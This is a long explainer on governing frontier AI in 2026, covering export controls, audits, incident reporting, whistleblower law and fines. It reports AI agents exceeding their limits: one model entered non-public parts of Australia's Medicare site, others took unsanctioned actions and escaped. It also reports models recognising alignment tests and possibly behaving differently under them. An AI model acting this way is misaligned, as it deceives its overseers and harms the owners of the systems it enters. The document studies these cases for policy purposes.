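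Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that access to a model could in time give away much of the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing it. But a skilled engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code. The deemed-export rule still doesn't treat handing over a finished program as a release of technology, so it would be odd to treat a chat as one.

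Legion LegalTech, a customer and American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little left to block.

Export controls also have limits that no lawsuit would change. They wouldn't stop Anthropic's American employees from training a model or running it inside the company, and OpenAI's models escaped in July during internal use. They are also little use once a developer has published its weights. But they might suit the earlier example of a developer whose model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Commerce can also send "is informed" letters about activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Those grounds fit this case better than military intelligence does, though Commerce would still have to explain why a chat with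 the model is an export.

### Is this licensing by another name?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the voluntary scheme was really a compulsory approval system from the start, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion.

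The best evidence for this is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next frontier developer come forward if the scheme was voluntary. Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A developer that hears this and has watched Anthropic lose its two best products for more than two weeks will probably treat an official request as an instruction. OpenAI complied while saying openly that it disliked the process.

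The administration denies that it is regulating the industry. The order disclaims licensing, Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and a White House spokesman described the policy as collaboration with industry leaders. Someone familiar with the GPT-5.6 talks told Axios that officials stepped in because that model was about as capable as Mythos, not because they had decided to be stricter with the industry in general.

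The president's order left Commerce free to use the 2018 Act, if that Act covers remote access at all. On licensing, the order says only that one of its own sections doesn't authorize it. Its general provisions preserve the departments' existing powers under other laws and say that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. Several critics claim that the letter to Anthropic broke the president's promise ten days after he made it. That may be fair as political criticism, but the promise in the order's text is narrower than they suggest.

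Still, no federal law requires approval before a release, and OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone in June. The letter to Anthropic did literally impose a licence requirement, but only for two models and only for foreigners. The government's approach since then is better described as a threat, which works much like a licence as long as developers believe Commerce would impose such a requirement again.

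In some ways this is worse for developers than a real licensing system. A licence at least gives its holder a decision to rely on, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June promised no such decision. The public doesn't get much from the arrangement either. An official said in early August that the voluntary framework was complete (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House didn't publish it. In September a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know in October, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. Around the start of November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite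 an earlier agreement with the group that had sued, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What would proper rules add?

Many who objected to the letter think the government should have some power to stop a model, but they object to how Commerce used that power. Anthropic said the government should have such a power on the day it lost Fable. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models that failed. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way.

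A published standard would have told Anthropic before 9 June what sort of weakness could get Fable withdrawn. Anthropic has since proposed scoring any way round a model's safeguards on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's facts are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first point, because other models could already do the same. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own case look mild, so a government would want to write its own scale. The government's test of cyber abilities is classified, and there is good reason to keep the questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But the government could still publish the pass mark.

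Written reasons would have shown whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, so the company had to guess which report the government was acting on. Reasons would also have helped other developers, who needed to know whether the same weakness in their models would bring the same response.

A quick appeal to someone outside Commerce who had access to technical experts could have tested the claim that older models produced the same results. Anthropic ran that comparison itself within about two weeks. Commerce's letter came without warning and took effect at once. An emergency power has to work before any hearing, and the European Commission can also act that early when a risk is urgent. But the Commission needs preliminary evidence of a breach, and it gives a company facing a fine time to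 reply.

Courts are a weak last protection here because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. That leaves narrower arguments, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A Just Security comment on the June order predicted that judges would immediately block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. They might, but a company that loses its best product overnight will usually find it quicker to negotiate than to sue.

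A new law would have its own constitutional problems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should protect free speech anyway. This matters most for developers who want to publish their weights, because a licence would determine what they may publish.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

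Safeguards against favouritism matter more because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company. Anthropic sued, and the case was ongoing in August.

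Governments can use their buying power to hold developers to account without any new law, for example by refusing to buy from a company that skipped a safety test. But Anthropic lost the government's business because it insisted on limits to how the military could use its models, not because it had broken a safety rule. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the next day. Other developers would learn from this to ask for fewer limits.

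The Pentagon reasonably worries that a supplier could restrict a system soldiers depend on, which is a good reason to buy from someone else. By applying the label, the Pentagon goes further and tells everyone else who works with it that Anthropic is a danger.

The feud made it hard to take the June letter at face value. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, saying events had proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked" Anthropic out of its building. The administration also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But it restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic. Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got only a request, but if Sacks is right, Anthropic had already turned down a request. Without written reasons, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce acted out of caution or spite.

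### What is Congress considering?

Members of both parties were unhappy with how Commerce had acted. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

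Three proposals address frontier models directly, and there is no public record that any had become law by early December 2026. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are bills introduced in August. The third proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, which regards both bills as early attempts to deal with the problems that the June letter exposed. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the decision.

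The third is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which in July was still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would set transparency and risk assessment rules for frontier models, provide for security testing, and suspend certain state AI laws for three years. This suspension is a form of pre-emption, in which a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The law firm Pillsbury describes the draft as bipartisan.

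Developers would gain a single set of rules, a real benefit if the alternative is fifty. But if the suspension covered laws like California's, the states would lose their safety-framework duties for three years, which is several generations of models at the current pace. That would be worthwhile only if federal officials got duties they could enforce, such as compulsory testing, and the staff to enforce them. The administration is also challenging state laws in court. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

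The Remote Access Security Act is the furthest along of the three reforms, having already passed the House. It would give Commerce a much firmer basis for its weakest argument, that using a controlled model over the internet can be an export. But it would do nothing about the secrecy or the missing right of appeal. If it passed without the other reforms, Commerce could send the same letter again, and the next company to get one would have less chance of beating it in court.

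## How can a government find out what happens inside an AI company?

A fine, a lawsuit or an export order depends on facts, and the facts about a frontier model are mostly in its developer's logs, test results and internal messages. A government can get them by making the company report incidents, testing the models itself, relying on independent auditors, or protecting employees who come forward. So far, the developer has a good deal of control over all four methods.

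### Why can't outsiders just test the model?

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test how it behaves with its safeguards on. These tests don't show what the model can do without safeguards, what a newer model is doing inside the laboratory, or whether managers ignored a warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Outsiders therefore rarely learn exactly how a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

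Even testers with good access may get misleading results, because models can behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

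If such a model behaves well, the testers can't easily tell whether it would also behave well in ordinary use. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) had already reported this difficulty. During a test in July, an older model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the Institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but they also stated more often that it was a test. The newer models may be safer or just better at recognising tests.

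Few people outside the companies can judge such results, and the companies keep hiring them. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report on California's law lists its contributors' later jobs. One writer is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, but another is at Anthropic, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

### How did Australia learn of the Medicare breach?

An incident report can reveal something that no test would have found, because it describes what a model did to real people or systems. But the developer has to notice the incident, decide that it counts and write it up. This can take a long time, as a case from Australia shows.

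In June 2026 an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into parts of a website that the government says were not public. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the government by email that the model had found it could send commands to the site's server through the public reporting tool, without logging in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from press reports and OpenAI's own account.

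| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the Medicare site |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber threats |
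| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks publicly about the breach |

The damage seems to have been small. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that when the news broke, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that the model saw patients' records. OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. The delay angered him more than the damage did, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint.

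For about eight of the 12 weeks between the breach and the email, OpenAI didn't know what its own model had done, and it needed better monitoring to find out sooner. Deadlines for incident reports usually run from the day the company discovers the incident, so even a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have made no difference in those weeks.

OpenAI knew about the breach for nearly four more weeks without telling the Australian government. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and it accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A reporting deadline would have helped. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said afterwards that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

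The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had sent five paragraphs to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took 12 days from the email's arrival to ask for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on officials' emails and texts. OpenAI should have chosen a better address, but a government that wants prompt warnings needs an office whose job is to receive them, and needs to tell developers where that office is.

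California's law probably did not require a report either, for much the same reasons as with the Hugging Face break-in. Even if it did, the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, not to Australia.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the Californian and EU rules by Gomez and colleagues. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses, and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. The second gap matters a lot for AI agents. One model poking around a statistics website is a minor event, but twenty such events in a summer suggest that a developer has lost track of what its agents are doing. A regulator can't see that pattern if none of the events are reported.

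Reporting duties can also discourage a company from looking for problems. If the law punishes a company for not reporting what it found but doesn't require it to monitor its models, the company can reduce what it has to report by monitoring less. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old records. To encourage such reviews, it makes sense to pair a reporting duty with a duty to monitor, and to treat a company that finds and reports its own failure more leniently than one that hides it.

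### What can government testers do?

A government can employ its own testers, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute and the United States does at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These testers can look for dangers that the developer missed or preferred not to investigate. They can also discover dangers by accident. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, the British institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

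Testers need access to the model, ideally before its release, and usually have to ask for it. A third party can also block that access. Until October 2026, the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving the British institute early access.

Schwab and colleagues looked at what governments can do with the results. They studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. They went through laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending proposals, and recorded each provision that bears on general-purpose AI in four areas:

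- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying what developers say about them
- prohibiting certain conduct and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

A blank in their data means that they checked the jurisdiction and found no provision in that area. The published figures are current as of 30 July 2026.

Sixteen of the twenty governments have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the study lacks the power to act on what it finds. The European AI Office is the exception, because the Commission can demand access to a model and then order it off the market.

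If testers in one of the other countries find that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, they can warn the developer, tell ministers and perhaps publish their findings. If the developer releases the model anyway, somebody else has to find a law that applies. Four in five of the governance bodies in the study have mandates older than general-purpose AI, so this may fall to an authority set up for a quite different purpose.

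One reason to deny testers enforcement powers is that a developer may hand over an unreleased model more readily, and talk more frankly about its flaws, if the testers can't fine it. But, as with an ombudsman, this works only if the testers report to someone who can act on what they find. A better arrangement would keep testers separate from enforcers but require the enforcers to respond to the testers' findings.

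The study leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models, so it can't show how the governments with the most leverage use it. The public still doesn't know how much the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's tests of Fable 5 influenced the Commerce Department's decision to restrict it.

### How much can an independent auditor establish?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both companies and non-profits, to use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. They compare this to financial auditing, in which outsiders read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors can rely on. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do harm without being released.

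Audits vary in how much they can prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions about one particular system. This is the best that anyone does today, and the researchers recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at how the company manages risk. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company.

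For the skipped virus test, an AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's report and run the test on the model the developer supplied. An AAL-2 auditor could also ask for the original records and interview the staff responsible for the test. The AAL-2 auditor would probably discover that the test never happened, but might not catch a developer that had forged the records and coached its staff, or one that had supplied a less dangerous version of the model than it planned to use.

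An audit also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. This is a good reason to keep evaluators inside the company instead of having them visit once a year.

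Two developers have begun to allow this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

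OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These terms are a clear improvement on the summer, when OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity in their investigation of the attack. Some redaction is necessary, since a report that explains exactly how to get round a safeguard would help attackers, but the company decides what is confidential. Delay can matter as much as redaction, because a warning about a model is much less useful a month after the model's release. The comparison with bank examiners is also too favourable to Anthropic, because bank examiners work for a public authority and are there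 whether or not the bank wants them, while Anthropic invited METR.

### What would California's AB 1 change?

California may soon require AI developers to invite evaluators into their companies. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). He left it to a group of experts to advise on whether developers should have to let evaluators in.

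On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would have the state assign evaluators to work inside every large frontier developer. It would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover last summer's losses of control, and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

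Several parts of the bill would close gaps in SB 53. A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so the definition would now cover a laboratory with huge investments but no revenue. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, whereas SB 53 requires only summaries of any assessments they make. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to disclose information about an incident. It could also suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

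The bill has some support inside the industry. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, names two OpenAI employees who want it passed and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will back it. They don't speak for their employers. The commentary also notes that the bill would lower the training threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, the figure the EU uses. The bill would then cover more models, so the state would need more people who can assess them.

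AB 1 is only a bill, and legislators could weaken it, as they greatly weakened SB 53 before it passed. Congress could also block AB 1. Newsweek points out that the draft federal law that would suspend state rules on model development for three years could conflict with the bill's testing requirements.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Johnson describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The evaluator can favor the developer without lying, by agreeing to a narrower question, accepting a redaction it should have refused, or describing a serious flaw as an area for improvement.

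Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, to supervise the system, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

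People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four groups that OpenAI has since let in, helped write the paper. They have an interest here too, because compulsory audits would bring such groups a lot of work. But they also ask for someone to police that work, which a group that only wanted business would probably leave out.

Under AB 1, the state would choose the evaluators, so a company couldn't replace a strict one with a friendly one. But if each developer paid its own evaluators directly, they would still have some reason to keep it happy. If the state paid them from its general budget, a shortfall could leave it with too few evaluators. The state could avoid both problems by paying them from a levy on all large developers.

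In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Johnson reports that the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower. Some facts about AI companies reach the public only because an employee takes a risk to disclose them.

### What protects an employee who comes forward?

An auditor may learn from logs that nobody ran the virus test, but an employee can reveal that the company knew, by describing the meeting at which a manager cancelled the test.

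A general California law already protected employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, either to the government or to someone senior in the company. SB 53 made that protection much more useful for AI, because failing to follow a safety framework is now a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the statute's major success on whistleblowing.

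SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk, and the employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A large developer has to give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform its board every quarter.

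If the developer had promised the virus test in its framework, any employee who told the Attorney General about the missing test would be protected, even a salesperson. If the framework never mentioned the test, a salesperson would not be protected, but a safety researcher probably would be if they had reasonable cause to believe the danger was great enough. A contractor hired to run the test would not be protected in either case.

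Earlier drafts of SB 53 extended whistleblower protections to any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators removed contractors in amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that December. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and trade secrets. Gandhi defended the narrower version as a balance, arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

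The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the protection as covering warnings employees make before any harm occurs. The newspaper therefore goes too far when it concludes that employees are mostly protected only after someone has been hurt.

Its other criticisms hold up better. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. The Institute similarly notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a danger of significant harm to one person. Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is also weak for reports that go only to the Attorney General, who isn't a competitor. Leaving out contractors is hard to justify when developers often hire them to look for dangerous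 behaviour in models. Outside evaluators aren't protected either, although they may be the ones who find a problem.

A company that punishes a whistleblower risks a state fine of up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a business with revenues above $500 million. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But suing a former employer takes time and money, and may make it harder to find another job in a small industry.

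### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

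The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something without permission, and a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. To judge, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

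SB 53 might not help the researchers much even if their account is right. It protects reports to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to certain people inside the company. METR is a private non-profit, so telling it about a danger may not be protected. The researchers would have a better claim if they had first raised the same concern with a manager, but they would have to argue that OpenAI fired them for telling the manager.

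METR and other evaluators now work inside AI companies, but an evaluator with six people can't read everything and will often depend on employees to say which records are worth reading. Employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR may decide to say as little as possible. A law that puts evaluators inside AI companies should therefore also protect the employees who talk to them.

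## Are the penalties large enough to change what companies do?

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small by itself to deter a frontier developer. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover might be large enough, but only if companies expect the Commission to catch them fairly often and fine them near the maximum.

### The deterrence formula

Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. In this economic model, people offend when they expect to get more out of it than they would by using their time and money lawfully. For a company that cares only about the average result, a fine deters when

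*q* × *F* > *G*

Here *q* is the chance that the authority discovers the breach and imposes a fine that is upheld, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The left side is the expected penalty, written as *p* in the two-company game.

Becker's full version accounts for the offender's attitude to risk. If *Y* is the income from the offence and *U* measures how much the offender values an income, the offence is worth *q* · *U*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *q*) · *U*(*Y*). If the offender values twice the money twice as much, this simplifies to *Y* − *qF*, and doubling the chance of a fine deters as much as doubling the fine. An offender who likes risk responds more to the chance of a fine, while one who dislikes risk responds more to its size. Becker cites research on seven American felonies, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. But those felonies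 include burglary and car theft, which may be a poor guide to how AI companies behave.

Raising *q* means paying for inspectors and courts, while raising *F* costs a legislature almost nothing. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely. The EU's AI Office similarly has only a few dozen safety staff but fines that could run to billions. However, Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when a punishment seems too harsh. The AI Act also requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission can't simply fine one company ten times as much to make up for nine it missed.

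### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes.

Measured against profit rather than revenue, $1 million was a little over two hours of Anthropic's $974 million operating profit in the second quarter. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it was buying expensive computing power on short contracts. Even so, a company with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit will hardly notice a $1 million penalty. A company with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold would take in that much in under a day.

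If California's $1 million penalty per violation has a 10% chance of being imposed, its expected cost is $100,000. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law "only in fairly egregious cases". That is a good argument for verification, but even if the state caught every offender, the expected cost would be only $1 million per violation.

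The EU's penalties are much larger because they rise with a company's turnover. The table below shows the maximum fines for a company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion. The last column assumes an operating profit of 15% of revenue, which was Anthropic's margin in the third quarter before stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

| EU law | Ceiling, as a share of turnover | Maximum fine | Days of revenue | Share of a year's operating profit |
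|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% | €1.5 billion | 11 | 20% |
| Data protection law | 4% | €2 billion | 15 | 27% |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €3 billion | 22 | 40% |
| Competition law | 10% | €5 billion | 37 | 67% |

### What is a month's head start worth?

Suppose the company in the table skipped its virus test and so released its model a month early. If it has a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine under the AI Act, the expected cost is €150 million.

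The company's revenue is about €4.2 billion a month, but it would have earned most of that from its older models anyway. If the new model raises sales by a tenth, the extra month adds about €417 million in revenue. If the company keeps 15% of that as profit, it gains €63 million, and the fine is large enough to deter it. But the company has already paid to train the model, so it may keep much more of each extra sale. If it keeps half, it gains €208 million, and skipping the test is profitable.

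To deter a company with €208 million to gain, the Commission would need a 14% chance of imposing the maximum fine. If the chance stayed at 10%, the fine would have to be about €2.1 billion, which is above the ceiling. The Commission may also fine well below the maximum. It fined X, a smaller company than this one, €120 million. A fine of that size wouldn't cancel the €208 million gain even if the company were certain to pay it.

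The 10% is a guess, since the Commission has not yet fined anyone under this part of the AI Act. The month's extra profit may also understate the gain, because customers who arrive in that month could stay for years. The company also gets the profit at once, while the fine may come years later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay for harm they caused, and identifies the mismatch between short-term competition and long-term safety as a bigger problem. That mismatch would also make a delayed fine less of a deterrent.

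*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of developers and the businesses that buy from them, finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety. They also reduce the profits from using AI, which might slow its adoption. But the study assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the chance of escaping a fine, the factor that matters most in this example.

### What the formula leaves out

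An order that stops sales can cost a company far more than a fine. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, the 18 days that export controls kept Fable offline cost about $230 million in sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warns investors in its share prospectus that this could happen again.

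The prospectus also warns of "significant reputational harm" among customers, employees and investors. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A prospectus lists almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how much business Anthropic has lost.

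Some evidence of how investors react to fines comes from data protection. *GDPR: Is it worth it?* (2024) cites a study of 25 fines by Ford and colleagues, which found that the companies' shares fell by about 1% on average within three days. That loss in value was usually far larger than the fine. For a company worth €500 billion, 1% is €5 billion, more than three times the maximum fine in the example. Researchers disagree about whether such losses last, and a manager can ignore the fall if the price soon recovers.

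A company also has to pay its lawyers, and its senior staff may spend months answering questions. Both burdens arise even if the company wins, so they do less to separate careful companies from careless ones.

Fines on a company fall mainly on its shareholders, while an executive who ordered an early release may keep the bonus for it. The AI Act's fines apply only to the provider. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that British financial regulation also makes individual managers answerable for what they oversee. But they warn that this assumes people can foresee and control the risk, which is harder when an AI agent chooses its own methods. A penalty can deter a manager from skipping a test or cutting back on monitoring, but it can't prevent an escape that no reasonable manager would have expected.

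Finally, many employees want to obey the law, whatever the fine. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) distinguishes companies that break the rules out of ignorance from those that break them knowingly. Advice may be enough for the first group, but the second needs a credible threat. Frontier developers can afford good lawyers, so they are rarely ignorant of the rules, although even good lawyers disagree about how the AI Act applies to testing. The paper also quotes a warning by Faure, a scholar of environmental law, that a very low fine "can have a perverse learning effect", because the polluter learns how little a breach costs. California's $1 million penalty could have the same effect on developers.

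### Have fines changed conduct in other industries?

Data protection is the closest comparison, because the EU raised the penalties. Under the old rules, the maximum fine in some countries was only a couple of thousand euros, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, raised the maximum to 4% of yearly revenue. Johnson (2024), an economist who reviewed the research on the GDPR, writes that the higher maximum ensured the law got companies' attention.

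Penalties can get companies' attention more easily than they can change what companies do. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) estimates that the GDPR caused a 60% reduction in a measure of the stolen data for sale on illicit markets. It uses a new dataset of data breaches and a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in a group affected by a law with changes in an unaffected group. Another study, reported in Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity*, found that companies subject to the law lost market value in the week it took effect but suffered fewer breaches in the long run.

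These results are encouraging, but they are about the whole law, which also requires companies to audit their data and report breaches, so we can't tell how much the fines contributed. Johnson also points out that companies outside Europe changed their practices, which makes it hard to find a comparison group that the GDPR didn't affect. A comparison with those companies would understate the law's effect if they also became more careful, and overstate it if thieves moved from European targets to easier ones elsewhere.

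The GDPR also shows that regulators may collect far less than they impose in fines. Ireland supervises many of the large American technology companies for the EU. It had imposed more than €4 billion in fines on them since 2018 but collected only €20 million, about 0.5%, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*. The paper appeared after Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, a fine TikTok appealed. Companies may still have to pay most of the money, but a long appeal lets them keep it for years, and some may win.

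### Starting with persuasion

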